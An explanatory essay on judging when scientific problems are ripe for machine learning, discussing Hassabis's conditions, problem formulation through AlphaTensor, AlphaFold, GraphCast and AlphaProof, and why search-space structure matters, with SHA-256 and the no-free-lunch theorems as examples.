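# Judging whether a scientific problem is ripe for machine learning

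## What the tests are and what they are meant to decide

In machine learning, engineers give a program data, or a task to practise on, and a procedure that adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs are good enough. They do not write out the rules it follows. Scientists have used such programs to predict protein shapes, forecast the weather, control plasma for fusion research and prove mathematical statements.

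Machine learning has had uneven results in science. In *A new golden age of discovery*, an essay from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, Griffin, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point to the protein program AlphaFold, whose database offers free predicted structures for 200 million proteins. Finding a single structure by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000. They also concede that some early scientific uses of AI have had "questionable impact".

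Suppose a research institute has five important problems and money to work on one or two. Its director has to judge which ones machine learning could solve now, which it might solve once somebody has gathered the data, and which it will not solve. A wrong guess is expensive, since a single project can occupy a team for years. Demis Hassabis (2022), DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, said in *Using AI to accelerate scientific discovery*, a talk at MIT, that AlphaFold took more than five years, with about 20 people working on it at its peak.

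A ripeness test lists one or more conditions for expecting machine learning to make large progress on a problem. Examples include AI researcher Jason Wei's five conditions, which concern how easily people can check an answer, and a 2017 rubric for scoring how well a task suits machine learning. The best known test is Hassabis's list of three conditions.

### The basic concepts

The simplest kind of machine learning is learning a function from examples. A function is any rule that turns an input into an output, and the program trains on many inputs paired with their correct outputs until it can handle new inputs. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids. It learned from structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over decades. Training adjusts the program to raise or lower a number called the training objective. For a program like AlphaFold,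 this is roughly how far the predicted shape is from the measured one.

Reinforcement learning does not need a supply of right answers. The program learns by trial and error to favour actions that lead to a reward. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself, with a win as the reward. It also guides its search with a learned guess. Before each move, it explores only the few possible continuations that its neural network (the part that training adjusts) rates as promising.

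Practice on the real system is often slow or expensive. In those cases researchers want a simulator, a program that computes what the real system would do and so can produce training data or feedback. DeepMind's fusion team practised on a simulator that the Swiss institute EPFL had developed for a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor.

The problem also needs a verifier, meaning any procedure, automatic or human, that decides whether a proposed answer is right or how good it is. In mathematics, the verifier can be Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof step by step. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026), Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, describes how his team built AlphaProof, a program that searches for proofs in Lean and learns from each one that Lean verifies. To give AlphaProof enough problems to practise on, the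 team tuned Gemini, Google's large language model, to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. Gemini is a general pretrained model, one trained on broad data and then applied to many fields.

Last, a baseline is the best simpler or older method that people compare a new one against. In weather forecasting, the baseline is numerical prediction, which computes the weather from equations of atmospheric physics. Good forecasts from a new program show little unless the program beats numerical prediction on accuracy or cost.

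### Hassabis's three conditions

In the Nobel lecture he gave in December 2024, after sharing the chemistry prize for AlphaFold, Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, listed what makes a problem suitable for AI:

- a "massive combinatorial search space";
- a "clear objective function (metric) to optimise against";
- plenty of data to learn from, or a simulator that is both accurate and fast to run, or both.

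The search space is the set of all candidate answers, and it is combinatorial when each added part multiplies the number of candidates. A protein of 400 amino acids has 20^400 possible sequences, or about 10^520, because each amino acid can be any of the 20 standard kinds. Hassabis cites an estimate of 10^300 for the number of shapes a typical protein could take. A computer that had tested 10^18 shapes every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10^35, a negligible fraction of them.

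A clear objective lets a team "hill climb", as Hassabis put it at MIT. The team changes something and checks whether its score went up. He was more flexible about data than the slide suggests. Ideally a problem comes with both data and a simulator, but a team with too little data to train on directly may have enough to build a rough simulator, which then generates more. The synthetic data is usually worse than real data, but in his experience it still helps as long as it contains some signal. AlphaFold relied on a variation of this technique.

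Go fits this description closely. The game has about 10^170 possible positions, the objective is to win, and the rules are a perfect simulator that takes very little computation to run. At MIT, Hassabis explained how AlphaGo Zero and its successors use that simulator. Version 1 starts by playing 100,000 games against itself, more or less at random. Engineers use those games to train version 2 to predict which moves version 1 makes and which side will win. The two versions then play a match of about 100 games. If version 2 wins at least 55% of them, it replaces version 1 and generates the next 100,000 games, which are slightly better. Otherwise, version 1 plays another 100,000 games and the engineers train a new challenger on all 200,000. After 17 to 20 rounds, the program plays better than the human world champion. Very few scientific problems let researchers make up for a shortage of data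 by running the program for longer.

The step from Go to biology began as an analogy. In 2016 AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, beat the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. According to Fortune (2020), a documentary crew filmed Hassabis on a walk telling David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, "we can solve protein folding". Hassabis had known about the problem since the 1990s, when a friend at Cambridge brought it up at every opportunity, but he had set it aside for later because the AI of the time was nowhere near ready.

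AlphaGo and Foldit made Hassabis reconsider. He thought AlphaGo had mimicked the intuition of Go masters, who train from early childhood. In Foldit, a puzzle game from about 2008, members of the public bend protein chains to lower an energy score. Gamers with no training in biology had found real structures this way, partly by making moves that temporarily raised the energy, which a program that accepts only improvements cannot do. Hassabis reasoned that if a machine could imitate the Go masters' intuition, something similar should work for proteins. DeepMind started AlphaFold almost as soon as the team got home from Seoul.

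Silver and Hassabis (2017) did not list the three conditions in *AlphaGo Zero*. They hoped only that similar techniques would carry over to "other structured problems", and named protein folding, energy consumption and new materials. By April 2022, Hassabis was giving the full list at MIT. In a lecture at Cambridge, *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2025) presented the conditions as signs that a problem suits the algorithms DeepMind had developed for games. In the university's write-up of the lecture, *Driving scientific discovery with AI*, he describes 15 years of work on games and science as one effort to make search "tractable".

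Much of the list, then, describes what one laboratory's tools do well, and AlphaFold had already succeeded in 2020, before the MIT talk. The fact that protein folding passes the test is therefore weak evidence for the test. The language of search also fits some problems better than others. AlphaGo searches a tree of moves, but AlphaFold 2, the version that succeeded, goes from sequence to structure in one trained system that refines its own output over several passes. "Searching 10^300 shapes" describes that process only loosely. Hassabis also ties the conditions to "the AI techniques we have today" in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview with his Google colleague James Manyika.

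### Root nodes, and problems to store for later

The three conditions are only part of how DeepMind chooses problems. Griffin and colleagues write that the science team starts by asking whether a problem is significant enough to justify a large investment. Hassabis pictures science as a tree of knowledge and looks for "root node" problems, whose solution would open new branches of research. Protein structure prediction is the usual example, because so much of drug discovery and the study of disease builds on it. Quantum chemistry is another example.

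The team asks only then whether AI would be "suitable and additive", using much the same list as the Nobel slide. Often a problem suits AI in principle but the inputs are not yet in place, so the team saves it for later. Hassabis himself kept protein folding in reserve for about 20 years.

The fusion project shows how a problem that was set aside can become ready for machine learning. The team had too little data from real reactors to learn from. Then a new reinforcement learning algorithm, maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, and a fast, accurate simulator from EPFL became available at about the same time. The importance of fusion had not changed. But setting a problem aside is of little use unless someone records which dataset, simulator or algorithm it needs, and reconsiders the problem when that becomes available.

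Griffin and colleagues report from their interviews with researchers that a good problem statement tends to allow intermediate results, because a team that aims too high can't tell whether it is improving. They offer only "intuition and experimentation" as a way to find the right level of difficulty.

Kohli also starts from root nodes, but keeps only the problems that scientists broadly agree traditional methods will not solve within the next decade. This condition keeps a well-funded team from spending years on a problem that ordinary research was about to solve anyway. But experts can be wrong about what their own methods will achieve in ten years, and if they are right that a problem is too hard for those methods, it may be too hard for machine learning as well.

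Read strictly, Kohli's condition would also have counted against weather forecasting. Griffin and colleagues call modern forecasting "a triumph of science and engineering", so traditional methods had hardly failed there, yet DeepMind's learned system of 2023 was faster and more accurate for forecasts up to ten days ahead. Kohli is describing what he wants for his own team, which is to work on the hardest questions with the best computing power and data. A small university group might sensibly prefer a problem where the old method works but a learned one would need a thousandth of the computing power.

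### Importance, learnability and added value

People who discuss whether a problem is "right for AI" tend to treat three questions as one. Is the problem important? Is it learnable, meaning that a program could pick up the pattern from existing data, simulators and feedback? And would machine learning beat the method scientists already use?

People were merging the first two tests before the current wave of AI. In *You and Your Research*, a talk to researchers at Bell Communications Research, the mathematician Richard Hamming (1986) argued that time travel, teleportation and antigravity are not important problems, whatever a solution would be worth, because nobody has a way to attack them. For him, a problem is important only when someone has a reasonable attack. That is sound advice for a scientist choosing what to work on, but it serves a funder less well, because a funder can pay to create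 the attack. Hamming's definition would rule out a problem that is worth solving but not yet learnable, while a funder should respond to such a problem by paying for data or a simulator.

Hassabis's list has gaps that show when its conditions are sorted by the question they answer. Data, simulators and a clear objective all bear on whether a problem is learnable. No condition covers importance, which he treats as a separate matter in the 2026 interview. The size of the search space bears on added value, because a rival method fails when the space is too large. At MIT he explained that his team seeks out enormous spaces because exhaustive methods cannot cope with them. Size alone does not make a problem learnable, however. The space must also have some regularity that a network can pick up, a condition Hassabis mentioned at Cambridge but which is not on the Nobel slide.

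Brute force is also a weak baseline, because hardly any scientist with a hard problem tries every possibility in turn. A new program has to beat the methods scientists actually use. For protein structure, the comparison was unusually clean because of CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994. In this blind test, teams predict structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. By Hassabis's account, the winning scores had stayed around 40 out of 100 for over a decade. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached an average error of 0.96 ångströms, about the width of an atom, while the next best systems were at around 3. The organisers had told DeepMind that a method needed an error below 1 ångström to be useful to experimenters, so AlphaFold 2 met that threshold and the other systems did not. Where the existing method is already good, as in weather forecasting, the added value may lie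 mostly in speed or cost, and a funder has to decide what those are worth.

The tests have to be taken in order, since each step needs the result of an earlier one. The first step is to restate the scientific question so that it has defined inputs, outputs and a score. The later steps examine the search space and whether it has any structure to learn, whether the score captures what scientists care about, the supply of data or simulators, and how hard it is to check an answer. How far to trust the verdict depends on what experts expected before the breakthroughs in weather and protein structure, how the tests fare against known successes and failures, and how governments and funders have used them. The tests are hard to apply to problems with no agreed objective, and general pretrained models may make them obsolete. Alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend,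 faces both difficulties.

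## Restating a scientific question so that a machine can learn it

Hassabis's conditions apply to a formulation, meaning one particular choice of input, output and score, rather than to a whole subject such as biology or the weather. One subject can have several formulations, and one may pass a ripeness test while another fails.

Matrix multiplication makes a good first example. It is small enough to work by hand, and mathematicians ask two quite different questions about it.

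### Matrix multiplication as a game

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two 2×2 matrices A and B, you compute each entry of the answer C from a row of A and a column of B. The top right entry, for instance, is c12 = a11·b12 + a12·b22. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so computing C takes eight.

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out his products:

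- p1 = a11 (b12 − b22)
- p2 = (a11 + a12) b22
- p3 = (a21 + a22) b11
- p4 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)
- p5 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
- p6 = a22 (b21 − b11)
- p7 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)

Every entry of C is a sum or difference of these products. The top right entry is p1 + p2, which expands to a11·b12 − a11·b22 + a11·b22 + a12·b22. The two middle terms cancel, leaving a11·b12 + a12·b22, which is the correct entry.

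Saving one multiplication out of eight matters because the entries can themselves be matrices. To multiply two 1,024×1,024 matrices, Strassen's method divides each into quarters and computes seven products of 512×512 matrices. Each of those products requires seven smaller ones, and after ten rounds only single numbers remain. The total is 7^10, or 282,475,249 multiplications, compared with 8^10, or 1,073,741,824, for the school method. For n×n matrices, the number of multiplications grows as n^(log2 7), or about n^2.81, compared with n^3 for the school method.

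A learning program can't work directly from the goal "find a faster way to multiply matrices". In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the problem into a single-player game and trained AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program based on AlphaZero, to play it.

The starting position is a tensor, here a three-dimensional block of numbers whose axes list the entries of A, B and C. For 2×2 matrices, it has 4×4×4 = 64 cells. Each cell corresponds to one entry from each matrix. It holds 1 if the product of the entries from A and B is one of the terms added to get the entry of C, and 0 otherwise. Eight cells hold a 1.

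For each move, the player writes down three lists of four numbers, u, v and w. The list u sets which entries of A to add together, v does the same for B, and w sets which entries of C receive the product. The three lists define a second block, called a rank-one tensor, in which cell (i, j, k) holds u_i × v_j × w_k. The game subtracts this block from the current position. Each move therefore stands for one multiplication, and once every cell is zero, the list of moves is a correct algorithm for any pair of matrices and needs no separate check.

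The school method clears one cell per move and takes eight moves, while Strassen's takes seven. With the entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, Strassen's move p1 has u = (1, 0, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0, −1) and w = (0, 1, 0, 1), where w has two 1s because p1 goes into both c12 and c22. This move changes four cells. One goes from 1 to 0, as desired, but the other three were already 0 and now hold −1, 1 and 1, so the block goes from eight non-zero cells to ten. A player who counted zeros would reject the move, yet six more moves finish the game. AlphaTensor's network instead learns to estimate how many moves remain from a given position.

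The player loses one point per move, so the school method scores −8 and Strassen's method −7. If the player hits the move limit with a non-zero block, it also loses points equal to an upper bound on the number of moves still needed to reach zero. An unfinished game that came close to zero therefore scores better than one that made little progress.

Fawzi and colleagues also found an easy way to generate worked examples. Breaking a block into few moves is hard, but adding up randomly chosen moves is trivial and produces a block whose solution is already known. They made five million of these examples. Training on a mixture of these and the real targets worked much better than training on either alone, even though the random blocks do not resemble the real ones.

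AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method for multiplying 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications. For 4×4 matrices, applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, and whether anyone has found a method that takes fewer depends on the number system.

| Number system | Multiplications for 4×4 | Exponent if applied recursively | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 49 | 2.807 | Strassen's method, applied twice |
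| Arithmetic modulo 2 (only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0) | 47 | 2.778 | AlphaTensor, 2022 |
| Complex numbers | 48 | 2.793 | AlphaEvolve, 2025 |
| Rational numbers (fractions) | 48 | 2.793 | Dumas and colleagues, 2025 |

In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 distinct algorithms for multiplying 4x4 matrices with 49 multiplications, and none with fewer. AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system in which language models write and revise programs, reached 48 by using complex numbers. Dumas and colleagues note that someone had already announced a similar result. They then removed the complex numbers with an algebraic change of coordinates. Two papers from early 2026, *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, give further rational versions, also with 48 multiplications.

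AlphaTensor could not have found these versions in ordinary arithmetic, however long it trained, because its designers allowed only a fixed set of whole numbers in u, v and w, such as −2 to 2. The algorithm in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* uses fractions like 1/2 and 3/8 as coefficients. Fawzi and colleagues had warned that the fixed set might make the program miss efficient algorithms.

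The researchers also changed only the game's score, adding a reward based on measured running time on a particular chip. AlphaTensor then found algorithms that used as many multiplications as Strassen's but ran faster. Algorithms tuned for one chip did less well on another. Minimizing the number of multiplications is a different problem from minimizing running time on a particular machine, and engineers usually need to solve the second.

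### A second question about the same subject

Theorists care most about the exponent, which is the smallest power of n that describes how many operations it takes to multiply two n×n matrices as n grows without limit. By 2024 they had lowered the best known value to about 2.371. AlphaTensor would have needed a 4×4 algorithm with 26 multiplications to match that by repeating the algorithm, and its best used 47. Fawzi and colleagues were aiming at practical algorithms, so they hadn't failed. But a director who heard "reinforcement learning works on matrix multiplication" would have learned little about the theorists' question.

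OpenAI made progress on that question in October 2026 by publishing a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, over the complex numbers. The proof starts from identities for multiplying polynomials and uses Strassen's algebraic theory from the 1980s. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the argument, extends it to every field (number systems that allow division, such as the rationals or arithmetic modulo 2) and supplies a version in Lean. A second exposition, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026), shows that these ingredients cannot give a better bound.

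*New Math from OpenAI*, in the newsletter thezvi, lists the result as one of hundreds from a single general model, which OpenAI tried on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The input was a problem in words and the output was a proof, with no intermediate step like the tensor game.

Answering one question does not answer the other. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) turns the 9/4 bound into an explicit algorithm, but its author calls the algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constants are so large that no matrix used in practice is big enough to benefit.

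### Proteins, weather and proofs

In protein structure, researchers kept the same goal and changed the output they asked for.

For years a common first step was to predict contacts, the pairs of amino acids that lie within about 8 ångströms of each other. The program received a protein's sequence along with related sequences from other species, which help because positions that touch tend to change together over evolution. It predicted "yes" or "no" for every pair, and a protein of 400 amino acids has 79,800 pairs. A second program then bent the chain until it satisfied the predicted contacts. But a yes-or-no prediction loses a lot of information about distance, since pairs 9 and 40 ångströms apart both count as "no".

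The first AlphaFold, in 2018, predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids in a protein. For each pair, it gave a probability for each of several dozen distance ranges, and a separate procedure searched for the shape that best fitted those probabilities. Distances give more information than contacts do, including about pairs that don't touch. But the network was trained only on distances, so it got no feedback on whether the final shape was right. According to Kohli, this version led the field but was not accurate enough to be scientifically useful.

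AlphaFold 2 outputs the positions of a protein's atoms. Its main training objective compares them with the measured structure, and any error is used to correct the whole network, which engineers call learning "end to end". The program was now training directly on the structure, which is what biologists wanted. It is hard to say how much of the improvement over the earlier version came from this change, because the team rebuilt most of the system at the same time.

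Weather forecasters already had a very good formulation of their problem. Numerical prediction divides the atmosphere into boxes, uses equations to calculate how wind, temperature and moisture change over a few minutes, then repeats the calculation. GraphCast, a machine-learning system from DeepMind in 2023, doesn't use the equations. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours from now, and is scored on the size of its error. To forecast ten days ahead, it repeats this step 40 times, feeding its output back in each time.

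Restating the question this way makes training data easy to get. The European weather centre has reconstructed the state of the global atmosphere for every hour of the past several decades. Sampled every six hours, each year of that record gives 1,460 examples with known correct answers. Small errors can grow when the program uses its own output as the input for its next step, so the DeepMind team also trained it on runs of several steps.

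The old method is still in use, however, because both the reconstruction and the starting state for each new forecast come from combining observations with a numerical model. GraphCast's formulation takes "the present state of the atmosphere" as given, although working out that state is a large part of a forecasting centre's job. The formulation also suits a ten-day forecast better than a question about the climate in 2080. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) lists the step from present to future climate among the cases where learned solvers of physical equations still fail.

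Mathematics had the opposite difficulty, because a program can't score a proof written in ordinary prose, so somebody has to read it. In Lean, the input is a theorem in a formal language. At each step Lean displays what remains to prove, and the program supplies a tactic, a short command that might split the problem into cases or apply a known theorem. The proof is complete when nothing remains. This is close to the tensor game, with a list of open goals in place of the block of numbers, and AlphaProof uses the same family of search methods.

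A Go program can get more practice by playing another game, but a theorem prover needs statements to prove, and people had written relatively few in Lean. Gemini translated millions more into the language. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one, and its successes helped it solve slightly harder problems. A poor translation does little harm, because AlphaProof can still practise on a statement that differs from the original. For the hardest contest problems, the system also generated many variants of each problem and practised on those first.

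People translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. A mistranslation would have made it solve the wrong problem.

### How a restatement goes wrong

A machine can solve a restated problem without answering the question scientists started with. Channing and Ghosh reproduce an example in which a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) learned to predict the paths of planets with high accuracy. When researchers extracted the forces implied by its predictions, those forces looked nothing like the ones given by Newton's law of gravity. That hardly matters to someone who wants to know where a planet will be next month, but the task was wrong for anyone hoping the program would learn the law behind the motion, because it rewarded only accurate positions.

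Formal proof does not remove this danger. In November 2026 OpenAI claimed that the matrix multiplication exponent is exactly 9/4, so that no method could do better. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), an article on the technology site iXBT, the company's manuscript covers calculations that include division, but its Lean proof covers only those without it. Lean has therefore confirmed a narrower theorem than the one in the manuscript, and nobody had announced an independent check of the rest when the article appeared. Some caution is warranted because OpenAI had withdrawn three of its October papers over a sign error, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

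Sometimes the input lacks something the answer depends on. Several groups want to build a "virtual cell", a program that predicts how a living cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change. Channing and Ghosh point out that these projects often rely on single-cell transcriptomics, which measures how active each gene is in one cell at a time, without including mechanical or spatial constraints. The usual technique takes tissue apart to isolate the cells, so the data no longer show which cells were neighbours or what was pressing on them. If a cell's response depends on its neighbours, training a bigger network on the same measurements will not recover that information. A biologist could point this out immediately, but a machine-learning team might not notice for a long time.

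A third kind of bad restatement offers no intermediate results to learn from. The best known algorithm for multiplying 3×3 matrices, from 1976, uses 23 multiplications. Suppose a team had set AlphaTensor the goal of 22 in arithmetic modulo 2. Tomar (2026), in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23*, has since proved, with a computer search checked in Lean, that no such algorithm exists. The program would never have had a success to train on, and its failures would have looked like those of a program that needed another week. AlphaTensor's penalty for leftovers helps a player get from 30 moves down to 23, but it doesn't show whether 22 is possible.

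The reverse question, how many multiplications any algorithm must use, turned out to have many intermediate results. Tomar recounts how, in 2026, several groups raised the proven lower bound in arithmetic modulo 2 from 19 to 20, then 21, then 22. Tomar built on earlier groups' published tables of partial bounds, reduced the last step to 75,327,600 candidate sets and ruled out every one. When fractions are allowed, the minimum is still known only to be between 19 and 23.

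A problem that comes without intermediate results may still be worth considering, because people can sometimes create them. AlphaProof's variants and AlphaTensor's random blocks supply easier versions of a task that otherwise gives little feedback. When a team proposes a problem with an all-or-nothing score, a funder can reasonably ask what the program will learn from in its first month.

### Who can do this work

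Restating a question well requires knowing both what the field needs and what a program can learn, and one person rarely knows both. Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, argued in the 1970s that much of the work of solving a problem is giving it a structure.

Channing and Ghosh, of the AI company Hugging Face, describe how scientists and machine-learning researchers misread each other. A biologist who studies protein folding wants to know which interactions between amino acids hold the protein together, so that she can choose which mutations to try. A machine-learning researcher may be satisfied with the top score on a benchmark, even if no one can interpret the model. In their climate example, a program predicts rainfall very well by memorising seasonal patterns in its training data, then fails when the climate shifts. Each side can leave the first meeting believing that the other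 has agreed to its idea of success.

They blame much of this on training. Few scientists learn machine learning as part of their degree, and few introductions to biology or chemistry are written for newcomers who are strong in mathematics. Their paper argues from examples and doesn't measure how often collaborations fail for this reason, but the examples fit the cases above. A researcher needs to know biology to see what is missing from the virtual-cell data, and needs some feeling for how networks learn to see that a yes-or-no contact map wastes information.

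In several of the successes, others had done much of the restating before the machine-learning team arrived. Mathematicians had described matrix multiplication as a tensor for decades before DeepMind turned it into a game, and Lean existed before AlphaProof. For protein structure, Channing and Ghosh give CASP much of the credit, because it set one clear task and scored it the same way in every round. Kohli adds that his team worked closely with structural biologists, including CASP's organisers. CASP fixed the final score but let teams choose their methods, so they could move from contacts to distances to coordinates and see each time whether the change had helped. A director can therefore ask whether a field already has an agreed formal description of its problem or a shared competition. If it has neither, somebody will have to create one, and that may take longer than training the model.

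This work is hard to schedule. A funder can pay a few people from both fields to work together for six months and ask for an input, an output and a score at the end. It can also have them imagine a perfect output and ask the scientists what they would do with it. That exercise would have exposed the problem with the planet model before anyone trained it. But the funder can't count on the first formulation being right. DeepMind had CASP's scores to guide its work and decades of measured structures to train on, and it still had to rebuild AlphaFold between 2018 and 2020.

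## Judging the search space by its structure as well as its size

Hassabis's first condition, a vast search space, favours machine learning because a model trained to guide the search helps most where other methods fail. Scientists looking for a molecule, a proof or an algorithm have usually relied on intuition, trial and error or brute-force computing. Griffin and colleagues argue that these methods miss better answers when the space is huge.

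### Working out the size

The size of a search space is usually the number of options at each position raised to the power of the number of positions. Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, so there are 3^361 arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10^172, which the reference site MathWorld gives as an upper bound. About 1.2% of them are legal, or roughly 2 × 10^170.

| Candidates | Calculation | Size |
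|---|---|---|
| Shapes of a protein chain with 100 links, three states each | 3^100 | 5 × 10^47 |
| Possible small-molecule drugs | chemists' estimate | more than 10^60 |
| Messages of 256 bits | 2^256 | 10^77 |
| Legal Go positions | 1.2% of 3^361 | 2 × 10^170 |
| Sequences of 400 amino acids | 20^400 | 10^520 |

Some of these exponents depend heavily on how one counts. For a protein of 100 amino acids, Encyclopedia.pub gives a range from 2^100 shapes (about 10^30) to 100^100 (10^200), depending on how many states each amino acid is assumed to take. The choice hardly matters to a funder, because once a space is too large for the existing method, a larger one doesn't make the problem any riper. Even at the low end, a computer testing 10^18 shapes a second would need 40,000 years to test them all.

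A much smaller space can also be too large if each check is slow. A laboratory that needs a week to make and test one alloy would take about 190 years to get through 10,000 of them.

### How proteins get through a space of 10^47 shapes

The figure of 3^100 comes from an argument about protein folding that is named after the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal. In the version in *Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992), a protein that tries 10^13 shapes a second needs about 10^27 years to try them all, whereas real proteins fold in seconds or less.

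Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, used a larger number, 10^300 shapes for a protein of 150 amino acids, and estimated that the protein has time to try at most about 10^8 of them. To explain how proteins still fold, he proposed in the same talk that small stretches of the chain quickly form stable local arrangements, which then guide the rest.

Zwanzig and colleagues worked out how much guidance a protein would need. In their model, each of the N = 100 links is either correct or incorrect, with two ways of being incorrect. An incorrect link costs an energy U. The average time to reach the fully correct shape is approximately

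T ≈ (1 + K)^N / (N·k0), where K = 2e^(−U/kT).

Here k0 is the rate at which a correct link goes wrong, and kT is the typical energy of random heat motion. With no penalty (U = 0), K is 2 and the numerator is 3^100, as in Levinthal's argument. If the penalty is 2kT, K falls to 0.27 and the numerator to 1.27^100, or about 2.5 × 10^10. With the rates the paper assumes, k0 is about 2.7 × 10^8 per second, and the protein folds in roughly one second.

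The chain still has 5 × 10^47 possible shapes, but a modest penalty has reduced the effective number of options per link from 3 to 1.27, and that reduction multiplies over 100 links. The model leaves out most of what happens in a real protein, including any effect of one link on another, and its creators did not expect it to be directly useful for studying folding.

They also borrow an example from the biologist Richard Dawkins, in which a monkey types at random until it produces Hamlet's 28-character line "Methinks it is like a weasel". With 27 keys, the monkey needs about 10^40 attempts if it learns only whether the whole line is right. If every correct letter stays in place, it needs about 105 rounds of 28 keystrokes, or roughly 3,000 keystrokes, even though the search space and the target are the same.

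A problem has learnable structure when partly right answers, or answers to similar cases, give usable information about the right answer. Karplus (1997) calls the opposite case a "golf course", a flat surface where the ball finds the hole only by chance.

### A vast space with nothing to learn

Cryptographers deliberately design search spaces in which wrong guesses give no clue to where the right answer is. A cryptographic hash function turns a message into a short string of bits, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to a message that produces it. SHA-256, a widely used example, mixes the message in 64 rounds and produces 256 bits.

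Nobody has published a practical way to invert SHA-256, which means taking a hash and finding a message that produces it. Yet on paper the problem meets Hassabis's three conditions about as well as Go does. Even if we consider only 256-bit messages, there are about 10^77 candidates. The objective is clear, since all 256 bits of the hash must match. Hashing random messages gives unlimited training data, SHA-256 itself is a perfect simulator, and checking an answer is almost instantaneous.

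Near misses carry no usable information, because changing one bit of a message flips about half the bits of its hash. If a team found a message whose 256-bit hash matched the target in 200 places, the hashes of messages that differ from it by one bit would still match in only about 128, the same as a random guess.

Goncharov (2019), in *Using fuzzy bits and neural networks to partially invert few rounds*, trained small neural networks to partially invert versions of SHA-256 with only a few rounds. Ordinary bits make training almost impossible, because a small adjustment to the network either leaves the score unchanged or makes it jump. He therefore let bits take any value between 0 and 1 and replaced the logical operations with smooth formulas, such as a × b for "a AND b". He tested each network on 1,024 new hashes.

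| Rounds, out of 64 | Message length in bits | Average wrong bits, network | Average wrong bits, random message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 6.1 | 32.0 |
| 2 | 64 | 40.8 | 64.1 |
| 4 | 128 | 110.0 | 128.1 |

The network's advantage shrinks quickly as the mixing increases. Some of that decline comes from the longer messages, which are harder to recover. The networks were also small by today's standards.

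Research on ciphers gives better evidence. Speck32/64 is a small cipher that scrambles data in 22 rounds using a 64-bit key. In 2019 the cryptographer A. Gohr trained a network to detect a statistical trace that a few rounds of Speck leave in the scrambled data. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues report in *SoK*, a review of the research that followed, that at eight rounds the network was more accurate than purely conventional methods of the same kind. It also helped to recover keys from an 11-round version with less computation than before. Later attacks reached 13 rounds, according to *Improving Differential-Neural Cryptanalysis* (2022), which is still nine short of the full cipher. Extra rounds remove the structure without changing the number of possible keys, which is always 2^64.

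SHA-256 shows that Hassabis's three conditions are not sufficient. It doesn't show how often scientific problems fail in the same way, because hashes, unlike natural systems, were designed to destroy structure. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis conjectured that a learning algorithm on an ordinary computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. If he is right, scientists can mostly ignore the hash example. But the successes he lists only weakly support the conjecture, because his laboratory chose problems that looked learnable.

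### What the theorems prove

Mathematicians have two sets of results on the limits of search and learning, and people often cite them for more than they prove.

The "no free lunch" theorems concern averages over all possible problems. If three candidates can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible sets of scores. Any method that examines two of the candidates will find a 1 in exactly six of the eight cases, whichever two it picks. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved more generally that, with finitely many candidates and possible scores, any two search methods that never repeat a candidate perform equally well on average over every possible assignment of scores. Averaged this way, a method that moves towards better scores does no better than one that moves towards worse ones.

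Wolpert had proved a similar result for learning in 1996. Every learning method gets an average of 50% of unseen cases right across all possible ways of labelling cases "yes" or "no".

Almost all of those possible labellings are noise, however. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this precise by measuring the length of the shortest program that could reproduce the data. Fewer than one random string in a million can be shortened by even 21 bits, while real datasets can be shortened a great deal. They also rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still fitted the true labels more readily than random ones.

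They conclude that real problems share much of their structure, so one kind of model can work on many of them. Their datasets are a favourable sample, though, because people tend to collect and publish labelled data when they expect the labels to be predictable. The theorems don't rule out success on any particular scientific problem, but they mean that success at Go is evidence about a new problem only if there is some reason to think the two share structure.

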